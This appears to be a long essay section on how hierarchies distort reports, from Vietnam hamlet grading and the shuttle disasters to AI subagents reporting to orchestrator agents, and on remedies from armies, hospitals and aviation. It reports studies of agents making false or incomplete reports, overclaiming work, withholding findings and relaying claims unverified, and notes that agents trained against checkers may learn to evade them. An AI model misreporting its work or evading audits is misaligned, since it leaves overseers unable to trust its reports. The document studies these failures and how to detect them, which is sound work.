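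From 1967, American district advisers in South Vietnam graded more than 12,000 hamlets every month, from A (most secure) to E, with a separate category for hamlets under enemy control. Each grade combined 18 indicators of security and development. An adviser could be responsible for dozens of hamlets and couldn't visit them all each month, so much of the information came from local officials. The grades also reflected on the adviser's own work. At the end of 1967, about two thirds of the population lived in places graded relatively secure. A few weeks later, the enemy launched the Tet Offensive across the country. The offensive mainly hit towns and cities, so it doesn't prove the grades were false, but it showed that they were a poor measure of the enemy's strength.

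In 1970 the army stopped asking advisers to grade each hamlet. Advisers instead answered detailed questions about it, and a computer calculated the grade with a formula that the advisers didn't have. An adviser could still give a false answer, but could no longer easily tell which answer would turn a C into a B.

### Certifying what nobody could do

*Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, describes a case where honest reporting would have been nearly impossible. It cites Wong's earlier finding that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. Even a commander who used every available day would have left 41 days of training undone, but headquarters still expected every unit to certify that it had complied.

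Wong and Gerras talked to officers of several ranks, so they give examples rather than rates. Officers usually began by insisting that they reported honestly, but later described deciding which requirements to meet and which only to report as met. One recalled that the smartest soldier in a squad would take an online course nine times so that each of the others had a certificate. Few called this lying. They spoke of "checking the box", or said the requirement was pointless and the report harmed nobody.

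Superiors often knew the figures couldn't be right but passed them on because they, too, had to report full compliance. The people who set the requirements then saw units meeting them and had no reason to remove any, even though no clever lie had fooled them. A false report can therefore sustain the requirement that caused it.

### Two space shuttles

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They warned that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints might fail in the cold, and the company had no experience of launches with joints below 53 °F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its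 flight, and all seven astronauts died.

The Rogers Commission, appointed by the president to investigate the accident, reported in 1986 that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the original recommendation or that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Marshall's managers had treated the matter as settled at their own level. The commission criticised a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

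The engineers' own evidence was also incomplete, which mattered whether or not anyone was hiding anything. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. When the commission added the flights without damage, the pattern became obvious. O-rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 °F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63 °F or below.

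In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of *Columbia* during launch. Engineers assessed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their results on slides. The title of one slide suggested that the test data left a margin of safety. The slide's last lines gave the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests, which made it 640 times as large as anything in the data. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

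The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003) devoted a page of its report to that slide, using an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data. The board pointed out that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk, and that "significant" or "significantly" appeared on it five times with different meanings. It criticised NASA's habit of using briefing slides in place of technical papers, and warned that explanations and supporting evidence are lost as information moves up a hierarchy. Managers mainly took away the briefing's conclusion that the foam was no danger to the flight, and paid little attention to the uncertainty behind it.

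Fear of the hierarchy also played a part. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, had pressed for pictures of the wing. When managers declined to get them, he drafted an email calling this "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it because that would have meant jumping the chain of command. The board also found that managers would not act until engineers proved the situation was unsafe, although the usual rule was to require proof that it was safe. Engineers could hardly prove it was unsafe without pictures of the damage.

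### How far the comparison with agents goes

Subagents have no promotions to win and no colleagues to offend, so most human motives for misreporting don't directly apply to them. But the circumstances that led people to misreport can still lead subagents to do the same. Wong and Gerras's officers had to certify training that didn't fit into the year. Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks with a built-in obstacle, often with an answer format that had no place to report failure, and those agents also made false reports. People can also bury an important finding without any bad motive, as on the *Columbia* slide, and a subagent makes a similar mistake when it lists the double charge as item 9 of 14.

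Xu and colleagues tested the comparison more directly with their four conditions from theories of human fraud. In their tool tasks, incentives usually produced more deception than threats did, whereas the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed talked mostly about fear. Making it safe to report bad news addresses a major problem among human employees, but it may help less with agents than no longer rewarding reports for looking complete.

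In a cheap-talk model, if a subagent and its orchestrator have exactly the same preferences, the bias is zero and exact reports are credible. Agents that work on one task with no interests of their own should come closer to zero bias than any team of people. But training with a grader that rewards apparent success could introduce an unintended bias.

A trained bias may also be more uniform than a human one. In a team of five engineers, one may want a promotion, another may be about to leave, and a third may dislike the lead enough to be happy to report a defect. Five subagents that run on the same model may all share the same bias, so there may be none willing to report it.

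The strongest reason to expect distortion to be easier to control among agents is that their reports can be verified, so they don't have to be what economists call "cheap talk". An orchestrator can keep every subagent's record and check a sample, whereas no manager ever had a full log of what an engineer saw and did, and nobody in Saigon could go back and count the bodies. Suppose the orchestrator compares one of the five reports, chosen at random, with its record after each review, and the check catches a false claim 87% of the time, as FaithDetector did. A subagent that overclaims in every review has a 17% chance of being caught each time, and an 85% chance of being caught at least once in ten reviews. The orchestrator would read about 150,000 tokens of records per review instead of 750,000.

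An employee who knows that audits happen may report more carefully the next day, but a subagent usually starts each task with no memory of the last audit. The audit therefore changes later reports only if a developer uses the result to alter the brief or the training. Without memory, subagents also can't come to resent their auditors the way Keil and colleagues' project teams did. The equivalent danger is that agents trained against a checker learn to evade it.

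## How an orchestrator weighs and merges the reports it receives

Even if all five subagents in the payments review report accurately, and the retry report includes the double charge, the release manager may never hear of it. The orchestrator has to collect the reports, decide how far to trust each one, settle any conflicts between them, and then start more work or write its own report. It can lose this finding at any of these steps.

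### Collecting the reports

Subagents launched at the same time rarely finish in step. Rahul Garg's *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026) describes a coding session in which the results of four subagents arrived out of order. Three took about 12, 5.5 and 7 minutes, and the fourth was still running. Twice, when the orchestrator checked on progress, its tool returned a subagent's full record, which was tens of thousands of tokens long. Those tokens stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later step. The orchestrator rated this as the most wasteful mistake of the session, but Garg had no token counts to confirm it.

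In the payments review, the retry subagent will probably finish last because it has to build a simulation. By then the orchestrator may have drafted a favourable conclusion from the other four reports. If it has also read 100,000 tokens of the retry subagent's dead ends while waiting, it may have trouble picking out the finding that matters.

### A listener and four scouts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether models notice that a source is unreliable. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts rather than models and covered overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener, but sooner or later a lie would contradict an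 honest report.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores the liar once its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes and a detour takes 25. Two honest scouts report 30 minutes for the main road and the liar reports 10. The average is about 23 minutes, so a listener that trusts everyone takes the main road and arrives late, while one that has identified the liar takes the detour.

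Claude Mythos 5 made the right decision about 85% of the time, even as the liar lied more often. The Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to a perfect listener, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

An orchestrator usually has less evidence for judging a report than this listener had. Only one subagent reviews the retry code, so if it falsely reports 40 clean simulations, no other report will contradict it. The subagent also reports only once, whereas the listener heard from the same scouts for 10 to 15 decisions.

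### Passing claims on unchecked

An orchestrator can also repeat the reports it receives without assessing their reliability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

That statement comes from a review by another model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft honest but pointed out that it didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves as an orchestrator. It recommended that the card acknowledge how little of the automated testing had covered multi-agent settings. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to analyse such settings. The statement is a warning about the behaviour, and the card doesn't give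 a rate for it.

Opus 5 is good at spotting errors in material it examines itself. In another test in the card, it received a small code base and a dataset, with a flaw planted in the data or in how the code handled it, and it flagged the problem every time. But a subagent's mistake is often visible only in the subagent's record, so an orchestrator that never opens the record will often miss it. This may help explain the undisclosed gaps that Smyth and colleagues found when they required agents to use subagents.

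Suppose the security subagent opens 45 of 60 files and reports "Reviewed all 60 files." The orchestrator writes "Security review complete." The release manager will probably assume the orchestrator confirmed this, but the orchestrator is only repeating the subagent's claim about its own work.

### Four people choosing a candidate

An orchestrator can reach the wrong conclusion from five honest reports if most of the evidence in them supports it. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profiles", in which everyone knows the facts that favour a wrong choice, but only one person knows each fact that favours the right one.

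Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In others, each member read only part of it, although the group together had every fact. The table shows how one way of dividing the information made A look worse than B.

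| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |

*The split in one version of the experiment by Stasser and Titus, leaving out neutral facts and the third candidate.*

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. Discussion should have helped the groups with split information by letting members share A's other good points, but in the version in the table, support for A fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. The experimenters had even told the students that other members might have different information.

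Stasser and Titus attribute this to people mentioning only some of what they know, which makes a fact more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time, and one that a single member knows comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer.

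The researchers had expected disagreement to make groups share more, so in another version they led half of each group to prefer B and the other half C. But those groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the groups in the table, though the difference may be due to chance. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of such studies, which also found that groups talked much more about what everyone knew and chose correctly less often when the facts were split among members.

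### The same problem in groups of agents

Anthropic gave hidden profiles to groups of four agents, which discussed two options in a decision about hiring, investment or buying property and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and 17–36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right in close to 100% of episodes. Groups of the other models did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time.

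For a group to succeed, the agent with the decisive fact has to recognise its importance and mention it, and the others have to believe it over what looks like a consensus. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) investigates which of these steps fails. On its 65 tasks, groups averaged 30.1% across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The researchers then changed how the groups communicated on 18 of the tasks.

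| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

*Correct decisions in the experiments by Li and colleagues.*

In the third arrangement, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and what was still uncertain.

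These models are old, but the pattern is informative. The agents nearly always chose correctly once all the facts were shared, so they failed mainly by not sharing them. Prompting them to share was only partly effective. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew, the groups reached 46.7% accuracy on three tasks. Larger groups also tended to do worse, with accuracy falling from 51.4% with three agents to 2.3% with seven, though the larger groups had different tasks.

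The payments subagents don't discuss their findings, so the others can't talk the retry subagent out of mentioning the double charge. But any of them can run the test suite, so all five reports may mention that the 412 tests pass, while only one mentions that a customer paid twice. The results with full disclosure suggest that an orchestrator will usually weigh these facts correctly if the retry subagent states the double charge plainly. However, an example task from Li and colleagues had only 11 facts, and five code reviews can easily contain hundreds.

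### Why more suspicion doesn't solve both problems

The listener in the scout experiment needs to doubt a source that the others contradict, but a group with a hidden profile needs to believe one member against everyone else. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more suspicious would therefore help with the first problem and worsen the second. An orchestrator that accepts a claim only if a second report supports it will reject most lies, but it will also reject the report of the double charge, because only the retry subagent could have seen the charge.

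Suppose the retry report alone would make the orchestrator 80% sure that the defect is real, which is odds of 4 to 1. The other four subagents each report "No problems found." If the orchestrator assumes that each of them had a 50% chance of catching the defect, each report halves the odds:

4 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = ¼

The odds that the defect exists are now 1 to 4, so the orchestrator is only 20% sure of it. But the other subagents never tested what happens when the bank approves late. They would have reported no problems whether or not the defect existed, so their reports should have left the odds at 4 to 1.

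The orchestrator needs to know whether the other subagents looked at the same thing. If two others had simulated late approvals and seen no double charge, the orchestrator would have good reason to doubt the retry report. But if a report lists only conclusions, the orchestrator can't tell whether the subagent checked for a double charge and found none, or never checked.

Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, so a model can improve on both problems. The conflict arises when a developer changes only the general level of suspicion. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they told some agents to argue against the others. On three tasks, including one such agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

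People have institutions that make trust depend on the circumstances. Courts, in Anthropic's example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents don't have such institutions yet. A subagent typically has no reputation to lose, and the orchestrator won't remember it in the next review.

### Agreement between copies of one model

Having several subagents check an important finding is less useful than it looks if they all run on the same model.

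Suppose an engineer fixes the retry code, and three subagents each check whether the fix works. Each gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. All three would be right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong would be

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.729) = 0.14%

Now suppose that half of each subagent's errors come from a misunderstanding that all three share. In 5% of cases they are all wrong together. In the other 95%, each makes its own errors 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. All three are then wrong 5.0% of the time and right 80.8% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

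0.050 / (0.050 + 0.808) = 5.8%

Agreement has reduced the chance of error from 10% to 5.8%, whereas independent checks would have reduced it to 0.14%. Even a majority vote of a thousand subagents would be wrong in the 5% of cases where they share the misunderstanding.

Real models share many of their errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined models that had answered each question 50 times. On 77% of a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong for 48% of these high-agreement questions. A current model would get far more of the questions right, but the result shows that a model can be very consistent without being reliable. Agreement still had some value, since it correlated weakly with correctness in every comparison.

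Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

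Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choices, even when nothing requires them to. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". But agents on the same model can find different things if they have different assignments. When Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for software vulnerabilities, agents that each searched a fixed part of the code found 21. A team of 45 agents that coordinated through a forum and chose where to look used about four times as many tokens and found 266, but it missed 9 of the 21 that the other agents had found.

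Subagents can also agree because they used the same source. If three of them report that the bank answers within 10 seconds, they may all have read the same outdated code comment. A double charge that shows up in both a simulation and a log from the live system is better confirmed than one reported by three reviews of the same code.

### Settling conflicts and writing the result

After judging the reports, the orchestrator still has to merge them into one account. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways this went wrong when groups of agents estimated probabilities. In one case, agents with a minority view abandoned it when the others criticised it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, the agents drifted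 towards a midpoint between their views.

Averaging can be a reasonable way to merge two estimates of the same number, but not findings about different things. "Customers can pay twice" and "All 412 tests pass" are both true, but an orchestrator that treats them as opposing opinions might write "Minor timeout risk; otherwise well tested." Neither subagent found that the risk was minor, and the release manager would probably ship the release after reading that summary.

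The first large attempt to count such failures came from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems, built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, into 14 types. Four of them are relevant to merging reports:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An agent withheld information | 0.85% |
| An agent ignored another's input | 1.9% |
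| Verification was missing or incomplete | 8.2% |
| Verification was done incorrectly | 9.1% |

In one case of withholding, an agent handling a phone app knew what form of username the login required but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing. Such cases were rare, and problems with checking were about 20 times as common. But annotators can easily overlook an omission if nothing later in the run reveals it, so the true share of withholding may be higher.

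*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used the same 14 types and found withholding much more often, in 18.5% and 18.7% of conversations in the two conditions compared. The training method it proposes made agents ignore each other's input less often but left withholding almost unchanged. The higher figures don't show that agents withhold more than they did in 2025, because the study counted conversations instead of failures, used small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and included tasks that deliberately split the facts between agents.

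*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each have private information. It lists "delegation without integration" among the failures and matches it to the earlier category of ignored input. In the payments review, this failure would occur if the orchestrator commissioned the retry review, received the report with the double charge, and wrote its conclusion without using the report.

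## How armies, hospitals and aviation get accurate reports to decision-makers

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs listed ways in which the head of a hierarchy can counter distorted reports. Suppose again that five engineers carry out the payments review and report through a team lead who wants a quick release. The release manager could

- have a second engineer review the retry code as well (redundancy)
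- ask the retry engineer directly instead of waiting for the lead's report (bypassing)
- abolish the lead's job, so that all five engineers report to the release manager (fewer levels)
- mark down the lead's estimates, because the lead always makes releases sound readier than they are (discounting known bias).

A second review takes about as much work as the first and adds little if the second engineer starts by reading the first one's notes. Bypassing the lead may cause resentment. Without a lead, the release manager has to read five reports and spot the connections between them. Discounting the lead's estimates of readiness works only if their bias is steady. If they are always 10 points too high, subtracting 10 corrects them. If half are 20 points too high and the rest are accurate, subtracting 10 leaves every estimate off by 10 points.

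Downs also recommended messages that leave little room for distortion, such as fixed categories, and armies and hospitals use several devices of this kind. He argued from how officials behave and didn't test any of his remedies. The evidence for the devices varies a lot.

| Device | Downs's remedy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's own observers | Bypassing and redundancy | Military history |
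| A list of what subordinates must report, and fixed report formats | Messages that are hard to distort | Military doctrine |
| Separate grades for the source and the claim | Discounting | Experiments with officers, mostly unfavourable |
| Fixed terms for likelihood | Messages that are hard to distort | A randomised experiment with readers |
| Structured handover between shifts | Messages that are hard to distort | Hospital studies, including randomised trials |
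| Repeating a message back | Redundancy | Counts of errors caught at work |
| Confidential reports to an outside body | Bypassing | Case histories |

*Devices for getting accurate reports to decision-makers. None of them removes a level of the hierarchy.*

### The commander's own observers

Generals have long sent trusted junior officers to look at what a unit's reports leave out. The historian Martin van Creveld called this a "directed telescope". *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) traces the practice from Alexander the Great to the Israeli army. Napoleon found routine reports short on detail and often biased about morale and leadership, so he sent aides to check them. He told one aide to visit a corps and describe its infantry, artillery, supplies and hospitals, and the rumours going round.

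One reason Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery used observers was a question he heard as a young staff officer in the First World War. After the fighting at Passchendaele, the British armies' chief of staff asked why nobody had told him what conditions the soldiers faced. In the Second World War, Montgomery kept six to eight liaison officers, mostly majors with combat experience. Each day they drove to different parts of the front, where they could question any commander, and then reported to Montgomery in person. He asked one of them to find out how far forward a unit's patrols really were, how much ammunition it had and what its commander planned for the next day. Winston Churchill watched the officers report for nearly two hours and valued the system as a check on the reports headquarters sent in.

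The British army also had a regiment called Phantom, whose patrols were posted with units near the front and radioed news to higher headquarters, usually within half an hour of the event. When Allied forces closed the Falaise pocket in Normandy in 1944, Phantom patrols were the first to make contact, so two corps commanders learned of their forces' link-up before the commanders of the leading divisions did.

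Units often took such observers for spies. Some of General George Patton's officers compared his patrols to the Gestapo. Suspicion was justified in the First World War, when many officers under the French commander Joseph Joffre lost their commands after a liaison officer's unfavourable report. A commander who expects to be dismissed over a bad report has more reason to hide problems from the next observer. General Dwight Eisenhower praised the wartime information services, but warned that careless use of them could damage relations between commanders.

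Armies found several ways to reduce the resentment. Phantom officers had to send facts without their own conclusions, and to name the source of each message. Patton's patrols couldn't send anything until the host unit's operations officer or another responsible officer had approved it. This reassured the units, but it also let them filter reports that were meant to bypass them. The German army avoided that problem in the First World War by sending each staff officer to the same stretch of front every week. As the local commanders got to know the officer, they became more candid.

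Teams of observers are also hard to maintain. Montgomery used some of his best young officers as observers, and a high proportion of them died. The US Army disbanded its liaison units soon after the war because it couldn't afford them in peacetime.

The historical cases show that observers can bring better information sooner, but not how often this improves decisions. Griffin chose cases for which the US Army's staff college had sources. Most feature famous and successful commanders, and nobody has counted the generals who lost despite having good observers. Griffin also mentions commanders who failed in battle because they took their observers' reports at face value, so a directed telescope can replace one unchecked report with another.

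### Deciding in advance what must come up

A commander can get information by sending an observer to look, but telling everyone in advance what to report takes less effort. In US military doctrine, these instructions are called the commander's critical information requirements. NDU Press (2024) quotes the official definition, "elements of information the commander identifies as being critical to timely decision making". Each concerns either the enemy or the commander's own forces.

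The release manager could write one such requirement for the payments review: "Tell me at once about anything that could make a customer pay the wrong amount." The retry engineer then wouldn't have to guess whether the double charge matters, and the lead couldn't reasonably leave it as item 9 of 14. People may also find it easier to deliver bad news when the boss has asked for it.

The requirements work only if the commander keeps them up to date. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes a division on exercise that assessed the operation every day without deliberately revisiting the assumptions behind its plan. Halfway through, its leaders ordered a review of what they needed to know about their own forces. Although the staff were professional planners with a manual on the subject, they had trouble working out how to begin, and settled on going through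 the division's functions one by one.

A list of information requirements can also narrow people's attention. If the release manager asks only about wrong payments, an engineer who notices that the service writes card numbers to a log may not mention it. A paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff argues that these requirements should help commanders understand a complex situation as well as make decisions they have already foreseen. But the broader a requirement is, the less it helps a subordinate choose what to leave out.

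Armies also set rules for when units should report. The U.S. Army's *The Armored and Mechanized Infantry Brigade*, an older manual, has units report on request or by exception, meaning only when something has changed their ability to fight. This keeps routine messages from overwhelming headquarters, but headquarters can't tell whether a silent unit has nothing to report or has lost its radio.

Fixed formats help prevent omissions within a report. A soldier who sees the enemy reports size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment, in that order. The U.S. Army (2007) has published a manual of such formats. In the payments review, a required time field would preserve the 2:10 a.m. time of a duplicate charge, even if the engineer did not think it mattered. An empty field is also easier to notice than a missing sentence in ordinary prose. According to a U.S. Marine Corps guide for reconnaissance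 teams, formats also shorten transmissions, which makes a patrol more likely to survive, but using them takes training and practice.

All of this is doctrine based on long experience. Armies would probably have dropped a format that got people killed, but the manuals don't compare units that use these devices with units that don't.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence officers often have to pass on a claim that they can't check. NATO's traditional system lets them attach two grades to it.

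| Grade for the source | Grade for the claim |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

*The two scales, slightly reworded.*

The system is meant to counter uncertainty absorption by passing on doubts along with the claim. Suppose a contact at the bank, who is usually right, tells the lead that late approvals no longer happen, but last week's logs show several. The lead can pass on the claim with a rating of B4, so the release manager learns that the contact has a good record but that this claim looks wrong.

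The grades are useful only if people judge the source's reliability and the information's accuracy separately, and the experiments suggest that they mostly don't. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, cites a study of a US Army field exercise by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968). Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the grades officers gave, 87% were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2.

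Matching pairs can be correct, because reliable sources are right more often and a fair grader will give many of their claims a good grade. But the army's field manual told officers to judge each claim against everything else they knew, and that seems unlikely to have nearly always given the same grade as the source's record. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors' grade for the source about 15% of the time and with the grade for the claim 49% of the time. A flow diagram that guided them through the decision didn't help.

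Samet then tested how 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the grades. Only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. The rest assumed that a report with a good letter would probably have a good number too. Each captain was fairly consistent in estimating how likely a report was to be true, but the captains differed widely from one another. The writer and reader of a report graded B2 could therefore have quite different probabilities in mind.

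Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true. That would remove much of the ambiguity, but a reader couldn't tell a strange claim by a good source from a plausible claim by a bad one. The reader might call the source to check the first claim but look for a different source to check the second.

### Stating likelihood in fixed terms

Readers may also take words such as "likely" and "possible" to mean a different probability than the writer intended. In a CIA survey from the 1960s, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers put numbers on common expressions of probability. They agreed reasonably well on "likely" and "probable", but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers also consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts did, so warnings may have sounded weaker to the officers than to the analysts who wrote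 them. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main report series, according to another CIA article.

US intelligence agencies now use a compromise between words and numbers. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the agencies, gives seven levels of likelihood, each with a range:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
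|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in that estimate, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. A report on the payments service might read "Some customers will very likely pay twice in the first month. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we don't know how often the bank approves late." Analysts must also distinguish what their sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions, and explain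 what would follow if an important assumption were wrong.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether readers understand the terms as intended. The study gave 924 volunteers sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. Each volunteer was randomly assigned to see the terms alone, with a link to the table, with a pop-up note, or with the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

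The researchers scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the official range. For example, a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% shares 10 points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% for the words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. The link and the pop-up note made little difference.

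This is good evidence for repeating the range in the sentence, a very easy change that roughly doubles how well readers' interpretations match the standard. Keeping the standard in a separate document does little for readers. Even when the sentence included the range, average agreement was far below 100%. The volunteers were members of the public, more than half of them in Australia, and the experiment measured what they understood, not what they would have decided.

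Fixed terms also discard some information. "Likely" covers both 56% and 79%. If the release manager would delay the release at 70% but not at 60%, "likely" isn't precise enough to decide by, so an analyst who has a number in mind should give it.

### Structured handover in hospitals

Hospitals have tested their reporting methods on real work and counted the harm to patients. When one shift of doctors takes over from another, the new doctors depend on what their predecessors tell them. I-PASS is a handover method named after its five parts:

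- **Illness severity:** whether the patient is stable, needs watching or is unstable
- **Patient summary:** what has happened and the plan for treatment
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do, and by when
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the new doctor sums up what they have heard and asks questions.

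Severity comes first, so an urgent case can't get buried in the details. The fourth part passes on worries that aren't yet findings, which a summary of facts would probably omit.

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied the introduction of the I-PASS handoff programme on children's wards at nine hospitals in the US and Canada. The programme included workshops, practice sessions, a written handover document and observation by senior doctors. The study covered 10,740 admissions and compared the six months before the programme with the six months after it.

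| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

*Results of the nine-hospital study by Starmer and colleagues.*

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, which is about one fewer error for every 18 admissions and one fewer case of preventable harm for every 71. Once the doctors had learned the method, spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

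A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, such as staff gaining experience or the hospitals making other improvements in the same year. This is less worrying here because the doctors who classified the incidents didn't know which period each came from. Unpreventable harm also hardly changed, and it might well have fallen if the patients had simply been less ill. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and the study can't separate the effect of the five-part structure from that of the training and attention that came with it.

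Later studies have been less clear. In 2023, Starmer and colleagues reported that harm related to handovers fell by 47% when 32 hospitals adopted I-PASS, but that figure came from reports by doctors who knew about the programme. Randomised trials give stronger evidence. Parent and colleagues (2018) ran a stepped-wedge trial of a version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units in Seattle. Every unit adopted the method at a randomly assigned time, so the researchers could compare units that had switched with units that hadn't yet. Doctors were less likely to feel unprepared because of a poor handover, but patients didn't leave intensive care or come off ventilators significantly sooner.

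Jorro-Barón and colleagues (2021) ran another trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Handovers became much more complete, yet preventable harm stayed at about 60 events per 1,000 patient-days. The trial was small enough to have missed a modest benefit. Intensive care staff also watch patients constantly, unlike staff on an ordinary ward, so they may quickly rediscover whatever a handover left out.

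Structured handover makes reports more complete, in randomised trials as well as in weaker studies. Whether more complete reports reduce harm is much less certain, and probably depends on how easily the next person can find out what the report omitted.

### Repeating a message back

The last part of I-PASS resembles a rule from aviation. When an air traffic controller gives a pilot an altitude or a heading, the pilot reads it back and the controller listens for mistakes. The readback catches errors in hearing or writing down a message while the sender is still there to correct them.

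Readback errors are rare among trained people who use standard phrases. In the 1990s, Kim Cardosi and colleagues analysed recordings of US air traffic control and found mistakes in fewer than 1% of readbacks. Controllers didn't notice all of those mistakes, so the effectiveness of a readback depends on how attentively the other person listens.

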